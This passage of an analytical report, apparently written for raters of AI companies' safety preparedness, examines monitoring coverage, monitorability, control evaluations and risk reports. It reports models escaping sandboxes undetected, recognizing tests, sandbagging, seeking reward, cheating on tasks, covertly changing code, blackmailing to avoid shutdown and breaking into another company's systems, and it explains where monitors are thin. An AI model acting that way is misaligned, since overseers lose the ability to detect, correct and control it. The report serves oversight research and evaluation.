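The 68% also depends on harmful actions being spread evenly over the company's activity. If half of them instead occur in the 10% of activity that the monitors don't reach, only 500 of the 1,000 fall within coverage, the monitors flag 475, and staff stop 380. The company could accurately publish the same three figures while stopping only 38% of the harmful actions.

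Monitoring is likely to be uneven in this way because it usually works best on the tools that most employees use. Experimental agents and unusual research projects are harder to include, and some of them have the most sensitive access. ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. A scheming model might also learn where oversight is thin and save its misbehavior for those places. A monitoring system may therefore do well against ordinary errors, which aren't aimed at gaps in oversight, and much worse against scheming.

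Averages can hide weak spots at the other stages too. A monitor that catches 80 of 80 easy tests and 15 of 20 hard ones scores 95% overall, but only 75% on the hard tests, which are the kind a capable schemer would choose. Suppose also that 60% of alerts arrive during working hours, when staff handle all of them in time, and 40% arrive at night, when staff handle half in time. The average is 80%, but for an agent that acts at night the rate is only 50%.

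A rater should ask for separate figures for the activity that could do the most damage, such as work on model weights, training data or the monitors themselves. Full coverage of that work and 50% coverage of everything else may be a better defense than 90% coverage of everything. Anthropic's table partly provides these figures by treating consequential actions separately, but its categories are based more on the type of traffic than on the harm an agent could do.

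### How quickly a monitoring claim goes stale

How long a detection rate stays useful depends on whether newer models are harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing new models before release. On December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

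A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down, so one measurement is how much a model can work out without writing. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can omit content when told to, but not how often they do so unprompted.

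In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

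The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. If the model refused as often in the weakest sandbox as it did overall, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The institute was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% is still the relevant figure for judging monitors, because a company needs its monitoring most when a model does not refuse.

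Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. If a model recognizes a test, the monitor's catch rate in that test may differ from its catch rate in ordinary work.

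The developers' own results support this. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning.

Published findings about monitoring can become outdated within months. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 18, 2025) presented research on how easily monitors could detect misbehavior from models' written reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, did not materially reduce this at the scale used at the time. Less than nine months later, OpenAI released Astra, which Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described as better at avoiding monitoring. The earlier finding may have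 been right about the models it covered, but anyone who relied on it to judge OpenAI's monitoring in September 2026 would have been too optimistic.

Raters should therefore record the model and date with every detection rate, and give the rate much less weight once the company starts using a substantially stronger model internally. Even a recently published document may be out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi noted that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a lag that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. While the trend continues, an old detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low, unless the company has since improved its monitors.

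Some claims about monitoring will stay accurate longer than others. Coverage depends mostly on how a company sets up its own systems, so a new model need not change it. A new model could more easily weaken detection that relies on written reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, so a catch rate for those cases should stay accurate longer than one for short, simple actions.

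Companies can also spend more on computing to keep their models monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's abilities while being easier to monitor, but uses more compute. If a company made this trade for its most sensitive internal work, that would be a fairly credible sign that it had working monitors, because the extra expense would gain it little if they weren't there to read the reasoning.

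In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an effective safeguard at first, but said that more might be needed once a model could reason effectively in ways that monitors could not follow. Since Google now acknowledges that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, a rater could ask how the company will decide that a model has reached that point and what further safeguards it has ready.

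## What do published safety tests and risk reports show?

An AI company can test for scheming in two ways, which readers often confuse. In a propensity test, the company gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and records whether it does. In a control evaluation, the company assumes the model will misbehave and checks whether the safeguards would stop it.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested how leading models tend to behave as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes settings. Some agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. In similar tests the year before, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Case studies like these show that a model can fail in a particular way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work or whether the company that built it would notice.

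In a control evaluation, testers instruct a person or a model to act as a schemer and count how many attempts the safeguards stop. The result is useful even if the company's everyday model is hiding its goals, so it is much better evidence of preparedness than a test that relies on that model being honest. But companies have a fair reason to publish less about control evaluations, because a full account of which attempts succeeded would help a real schemer.

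### Why good behavior in tests is weak evidence of preparedness

A model that behaves well in a propensity test may have no hidden goals, or it may have recognized the test. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research was an early demonstration of this problem. The researchers taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting, then tried them on 26 kinds of test unlike those in the training. Covert actions fell after the training but rose again when the researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested.

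Both models are long out of date, but the 96% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that the problem persists. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs. At the usual 95% confidence, its true rate of misbehavior under those conditions is below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, a cautious rater would set those aside, and the remaining 40 would show only that the rate is below about 7%. Even that limit assumes that the model suspected a test only in the runs where it wrote about being tested.

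Training can also teach a model to behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it sided with. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

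A model that acts to get a grader's approval will do well on any test it predicts will be graded, and may act quite differently when it predicts no grading. The study does not establish how strong this tendency is in released models, which do get safety training. But its results give a rater reason to worry that some training improves a model's test scores while making them less informative.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results on how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

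| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures in this table describe individual models and are not a ranking of companies' internal defenses. Google built both Neon and Flash, yet their rates differ almost eightfold, with one among the best in the table and the other the worst.

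Outsiders can't infer much about OpenAI's defenses from Astra's first place either. If OpenAI's agents carried out a million tasks a day and cheated as often as Astra did in these scenarios, its staff would have 8,000 cases a day to find, and Gray Swan's results don't show how many they would catch. Testers may also have missed some cheating and counted it as honest work.

High cheating rates in tests are more useful to a rater than low ones. If a model cheats in half its test runs, a company that relies on it should find a lot of cheating in its own logs. If the company reports almost none, the most likely explanations are that the tests were unrepresentative or that the company isn't looking very hard, and a rater can ask which is true.

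### What a control evaluation has to state

A headline such as "our safeguards stopped 95% of attacks" is not much use by itself. Before relying on it, a reader needs the answers to six questions:

- Who played the adversary, and how capable were they? A monitor that catches an old model's clumsy attempts may miss a newer model's. A human adversary can be a tougher test than any current model. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, acting in place of a model, got past some of Anthropic's monitoring that spring, but thought that current models would find this very hard. The result was therefore more of a warning about future models than a sign that Anthropic's defenses had already failed.

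- Did the testers use the live system? Anthropic had to correct its April 2026 risk update on this point, because it had tested one component of its monitoring and not the whole system. A working component may also be switched off where it matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February listed filters against help with biological weapons among its safeguards. But from May 2025 until April 2026 those filters did not run on contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters guard against misuse and not scheming, but the lesson carries over: a company could have tested them thoroughly without discovering the gap.

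- How many attempts were there, and how different were they? Five hundred versions of the same trick are closer to one test than to five hundred.

- How many attempts got through, and how serious were they? Missing ten attempts to skip a tedious check is much less worrying than missing one attempt to copy model weights. A company can report the number and severity of its misses without explaining how they happened.

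- How often did the safeguards raise false alarms? A monitor that flags everything catches every attack, and is useless.

- What changed afterward? A company that found a weakness should say whether it fixed it and whether the same kind of attempt failed when the testers tried again. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the published rate describes the old defenses or the new ones.

False alarms are easy to overlook. In a hypothetical week, suppose that agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. If the monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions, staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which only 9 are real. If they have time to read 50, chosen at random, they have only about a 37% chance of seeing even one real case. A second automated stage, such as the one Anthropic uses, can reduce the number of alerts, but it will also discard some real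 cases, so published results should include its errors too.

A company with no working monitors would struggle to answer these six questions without fabricating records. A properly documented control evaluation is therefore strong evidence of working monitors in likelihood-ratio terms, even when the catch rate is mediocre. An unprepared company can pass a propensity test much more easily, since it needs only a model that behaves well or appears to.

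### How Anthropic argues that its risk is low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence in one argument. It covers the company's models as of July 15, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable successor, "Model 2". Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web, but its staff use it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that they use it to write software and generate training data, among other things. Outsiders normally can't see this kind of internal deployment.

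Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects a model's behavior in most situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in some. If a model schemed in everything it did and Anthropic didn't know, that would be unknown pervasive misalignment.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgment | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely | The model |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | The model |
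| 3. Models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | The model |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | The model |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | The defenses |
| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | The defenses |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently | The analysis |
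| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low | People |

Of these claims, claim 6 matters most for preparedness, and it is also one of the weakest. Anthropic says, in effect, that it is "somewhat likely" it could prevent a catastrophe if its model were secretly and thoroughly misaligned. The company's overall risk rating is low mostly because it thinks such a model is very unlikely to exist.

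A rater should separate the chance that a company has a scheming model from the chance that its safeguards would stop one, because companies with very different safeguards can report the same risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one company puts these chances at 2% and 60%. The risk that a schemer gets through is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. A second company, whose safeguards would hold only 20% of the time, would reach the same 0.8% if it put the chance of having a scheming model at 1%. If both had underestimated the chance of having such a model by a factor of ten, both would face an 8% risk. But if each did have one, it would be twice as likely to get through the second company's safeguards.

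### Data and judgment

Anthropic supports claim 3, that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four lines of evidence. Experience with its earlier models and alignment tests of the models in question each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

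Anthropic bases its conclusion of "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence together, and none of them supports so strong a conclusion alone. The experiments and the alignment tests produce data, but someone has to judge how well they represent real work. The track record of earlier models is also data of a sort, but a model that had successfully concealed its goals would appear to have a good record too. Deciding what a training process is likely to have taught a model takes a great deal of judgment, and so does combining the four kinds of evidence.

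Combining the four lines of evidence is reasonable, but how much they should move a reader depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a rater starts at a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would divide them by 81, lowering the chance to about 0.3%. But the track record and the alignment tests both depend on models not having fooled their testers. If the rater discards those two, the chance is about 2.7%, nine times as high.

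Claim 5, on the defenses, has more measurement behind it. Anthropic describes evaluations of its after-the-fact monitoring and gives the coverage figures discussed above. It also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. Reviewing logs later can help with reversible threats, for instance by finding a harmful code change so that it can be removed. For irreversible threats, such as a model copying its weights to the outside world, Anthropic has to rely on measures that block the action beforehand, including sandboxes, code review and weight security. It nonetheless describes both kinds of harm from internal use as "likely" to be mitigated. A reader might reasonably want a separate figure for each, since good results from one set of safeguards are weak evidence that the other works.

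Anthropic also calls mitigation "likely" for "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. This is hard to test for because each instance looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" for harm from customers' use of its models, though it considers such harm less probable to begin with.

Claim 7 rests almost entirely on judgment. No experiment can prove that every danger has been considered, so the best evidence is that competent outsiders have looked for missing ones and found few.

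Anthropic states four limitations, and they undercut particular claims:

- Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, which would weaken claim 1.
- Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to new ones.
- Models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the alignment tests behind claim 3.
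- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, which would weaken claim 4.

All four are mainly reasons to doubt the claims about the model. If any of them is true, the argument must rely more on claims 5 and 6, so raters should give the quality of the defenses more weight than Anthropic's overall rating suggests. Anthropic lists the limitations of its monitoring separately, in an appendix, where a hurried reader could miss them.

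The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Claude were scheming, it would have a strong reason to endorse a reassuring assessment, so a rater should pay more attention to its criticisms than to its agreement.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the overall risk with Claude Mythos Preview in use very low, but higher than for previous models. In August, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic still thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low".

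The rating came before Anthropic had finished studying the incidents. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in September. After a separate incident during British government testing, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

The argument behind the two ratings also changed. The category was "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. In February, Anthropic made four claims about the model and discussed the safeguards separately. One claim was that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had limited abilities to reason without writing its thoughts down and to carry out long software tasks. The August argument has eight claims, none of them about such a limit on long tasks. However, Anthropic turned the safeguards into claims with their own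 likelihoods, which makes it easier to see how much the safeguards contribute.

A model's incompetence is a safeguard that disappears as models improve. In February, Anthropic judged that serious harm would be "highly plausible" if companies routinely gave AI significant technical work with very little human oversight, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. A company whose staff rely heavily on a model like Model 2 is closer to that situation than it was with Opus 4.6.

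A company gains little by raising its own risk rating, so the change is believable. thezvi thought the August report was moderately good news overall, provided Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, because it had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. The change is less helpful for judging preparedness, because the rating could rise if models had become more capable, if the company had learned something unpleasant about them, or if its safeguards were weaker than it had thought. Each would call for a different response.

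A rater cannot safely compare one company's rating of its own risk with another's. A lab that rates its risk "very low" after a brief internal discussion has not shown that it is safer than one that rates its risk "low" in a 186-page report.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They therefore had more to read than the public did, but they did not independently examine the systems the report described.

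METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Raters should weigh these findings separately. The agreement means that three people with relevant expertise read the fuller argument and did not think Anthropic's conclusion was badly wrong. The criticism means that the published reasoning isn't enough by itself to convince a skeptical reader that the risk is low.

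METR had more evidence for an earlier review, although the later one covered a more capable set of models. In March, METR (2026) examined a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had non-public evidence from Anthropic and could also draw on its own measurements of the model. Its main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognize tests might weaken the alignment assessment. Anthropic listed much the same concern among its limitations in August.

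Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review and to redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes, including to wording and methodology, after hearing from Anthropic, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of their conclusions changed.

A lab's power to veto a review does little to weaken a favorable one. In the invented example where outsiders check every lab, 24 prepared and 7 unprepared labs pass. If the labs that fail can suppress their results, the 31 passes are still published, and a lab with a published pass is still 77% likely to be prepared. But the absence of bad reviews is no longer reassuring, because a lab would veto a bad one.

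The greater danger is that reviewers soften their findings to avoid a veto or to be invited back. More unprepared labs could then pass, so a pass would be much weaker evidence that a lab is prepared. METR's statement that its conclusions did not change offers some reassurance about the editing, but no statement can rule out that reviewers softened their findings before the first draft.

METR has done other work for Anthropic on different terms. For a September evaluation of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) wrote a first summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version for the model's system card. METR was not paid. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and it had 10 business days of access to run a few of its own tests. A reader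 who saw only "evaluated by METR" in a system card could easily assume a much more extensive evaluation. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a program that gives independent evaluators greater access.

### A public disagreement over a factor of two

METR's November review covered a different part of the August report, on whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research. The review matters to a rater because METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with the private version.

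METR and Anthropic had disagreed about this subject before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section from February, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the evidence supported it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

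METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Such evidence depends on outsiders being able to use the model, so for an unreleased model like Model 2, it doesn't exist unless the company provides it.

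By August, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment. Its best tests of models' research abilities had "saturated", as ai.rud.is noted, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic now expected serious concerns to begin once progress was twice as fast as before AI sped it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

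Brinsa reported that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

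METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but still thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In October, METR estimated the pace at about double, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Nobody measuring that imprecisely can tell 1.97 from 2.03. If a company assumes it hasn't crossed a threshold until it is sure it has, every uncertainty works in its favor. A rater should therefore ask what a company does when its estimate is close to the threshold, and whether it decided that in advance.

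Anthropic's public sentence left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about, although it was defensible on its central estimate and METR did not accuse Anthropic of lying. A similar omission would be harder to spot in the misalignment ratings, which use words like "low" and "somewhat likely" and have no figure such as 1.97 to compare them with.

The terms of the November review made such a comparison possible. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the missing material was important to the findings. METR's accompanying assessment also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which showed readers where the gaps were. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

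### The nearest equivalents at other companies

OpenAI's evidence is spread over system cards, research papers and its statements about safeguards, but a reader can sort it using Anthropic's claims as a checklist. The anti-scheming and reward-seeking studies are about the model and would belong with claims 1 to 4. The 30-minute rule for alerts and the reported decline in monitors' ability to follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning are about the defenses and would belong with claims 5 and 6. That decline is bad news, but it is more useful for judging preparedness than the low cheating rate of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The reader still has to work out how OpenAI would combine the good and bad findings to judge the overall risk.

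Google DeepMind's admission about Gemini 4 Argon should also be counted under defenses. The most relevant document from the company would explain whether it judges the risk from a particular model's internal use acceptable without further safeguards. A rater reading Meta's promised reports on internal use could start with whatever corresponds to Anthropic's claim 6 and check whether Meta estimates how well its safeguards would work against a model that always hides its goals.

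METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to a common standard because it covers the same questions for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its evidence dates from February and March 2026. To assess models the companies have adopted since then, raters mostly have to compare documents that each company designed for itself.

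## What do internal-deployment policies commit a company to?

A risk report covers a company's existing models, so a rater has to read the company's safety framework to learn what it has promised to do about future ones. Four details matter for internal use: what triggers the rule, which safeguard must then be in place, who decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and whether the wording binds the company ("will") or only illustrates what it might do ("may include").

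### Five companies' rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still applied in the summer of 2026, alongside the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May. OpenAI says the two together describe its practices. For Meta and xAI, the table uses wording that METR quoted in December 2025, though both companies had published fuller frameworks by July 2026.

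| Company | Trigger | What must follow | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Having models in use, including internal ones | A published risk report | Firm on reporting, but plans for better safeguards are goals |
| OpenAI | "High" cybersecurity ability | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | "Require", with no fixed list of safeguards |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in any tracked area | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Firm |
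| Google DeepMind | Strong ability to do AI research or act stealthily | Risk reduced to an acceptable level for "high-risk" internal deployment | Firm on the result, but the company may choose the safeguards later |
| Meta (2025) | "Critical" risk that Meta cannot mitigate | A halt to development | "Will" |
| xAI (2025) | Numerical thresholds for misuse and loss of control | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Optional |

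xAI's wording is the weakest, because a company that lists procedures it "may utilize" keeps its word even if it uses none of them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Meta's promise to stop was much firmer, but it covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so scheming alone would not have triggered it. The institute has since credited Meta with provisions on loss of control.

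Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally. For misalignment risks, which come from a model's ability to do AI research or act stealthily, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment. The internal commitment therefore depends heavily on which deployments the company counts as high-risk. For the stealth threshold, the company can also accept the risk without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. That judgment would probably rely on propensity tests, which a scheming model would have an incentive to pass.

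Timing is another weak point. Google DeepMind's risk-assessment process ties the full test of dangerous abilities to a model's first external release and calls for other assessments "as appropriate" during development. A rater should ask whether the full test came before or after heavy internal use.

Anthropic's policy used to require an "affirmative case" only if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, called AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how the company had mitigated them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published risk reports covering all its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, but a company can meet a commitment to report risks without keeping them low.

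The companies also differ in how clearly they say who decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, but these powers don't let it veto internal use. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the new governance section thin. The institute also complained that the five companies' frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide, so a rater should ask Meta and xAI to name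 the person or body that could keep a model out of internal use.

### OpenAI's rule on "High" cybersecurity ability

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

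If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it with strong security, guard against misuse before releasing it, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A High rating in the other two areas doesn't trigger the third requirement. OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently because a model skilled at hacking might escape its sandbox or disable its monitors, which OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

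OpenAI writes that this danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. That phrase appears only in the column describing the risk, and the column listing the required safeguards does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI also leaves itself a choice of safeguards. It could argue that a model is well aligned, that people and other AI systems oversee it reliably, that it lacks the access to do harm, or that it can't act autonomously. OpenAI describes these as illustrative examples rather than a definitive checklist. Whichever argument it chooses, it is supposed to set out the evidence in an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group then assesses.

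### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

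The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitment by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general, who enforces the state law that requires companies to follow their frameworks, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

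The critics' reading fits the text better. The list of required safeguards contains no exception for models without autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as its response to a model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it also covered only autonomous models.

OpenAI's reading is still a plausible account of what the company intended, and there are signs that it held this reading before February. When the Future of Life Institute asked in 2025 what OpenAI required before broad internal deployment, the company cited only its rule for Critical models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, interpreted the High rule much as The Midas Project later did, but added "probably". The post appeared almost ten months before the rule mattered, so OpenAI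 had time to clarify it.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but applied that rating as a precaution because it could not rule it out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark, but there it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguard. The system card also reported that US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This doesn't prove autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes the lack of precaution harder to defend.

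The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

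### How vague wording protects a company

To show that OpenAI broke its rule, an outsider would have to establish that the internal deployment was "large-scale", for which OpenAI gives no number of users or agents, and that the safeguards fell below the "High standard", for which it gives only illustrative examples. On OpenAI's reading, the outsider would also have to establish that the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no reliable test. OpenAI could later dispute any of these points without contradicting its published policy.

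The rule for Critical models has the same problem. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models in the Hugging Face incident had qualified on a plain reading, but conceded that the phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether they had.

A breach is easier to establish when the commitment is precise. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company acknowledged on its policy page that it had completed one set three days late (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's alleged lapse was far more serious than this trivial one, but only Anthropic's was indisputable, because anyone with the dates could verify it.

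OpenAI could make its rule similarly easy to check. For instance, it might promise that before more than 100 employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity, monitors that can block the model's actions will cover all its use of software tools. An auditor could check whether that was true on a given day. If 100 turned out to be a bad threshold, OpenAI could change it openly.

A company may write a vague rule in good faith, because it doesn't yet know what future models will be like and a precise rule can require pointless work or miss the real danger. But a company that never intended to follow the rule could have published the same words, so a rater should give vague rules little weight until the company explains how it would apply them.

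### Weaker pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited conditions that depended on their competitors' actions. The institute's reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Anthropic's policy change is the easiest to trace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic retreated from that commitment in version 3.0, and GovAI wants it to reverse the change. Version 3.0 also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free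 to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification doesn't help a rater predict whether Anthropic would pause.

OpenAI still pledges to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says some of its measures would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection.

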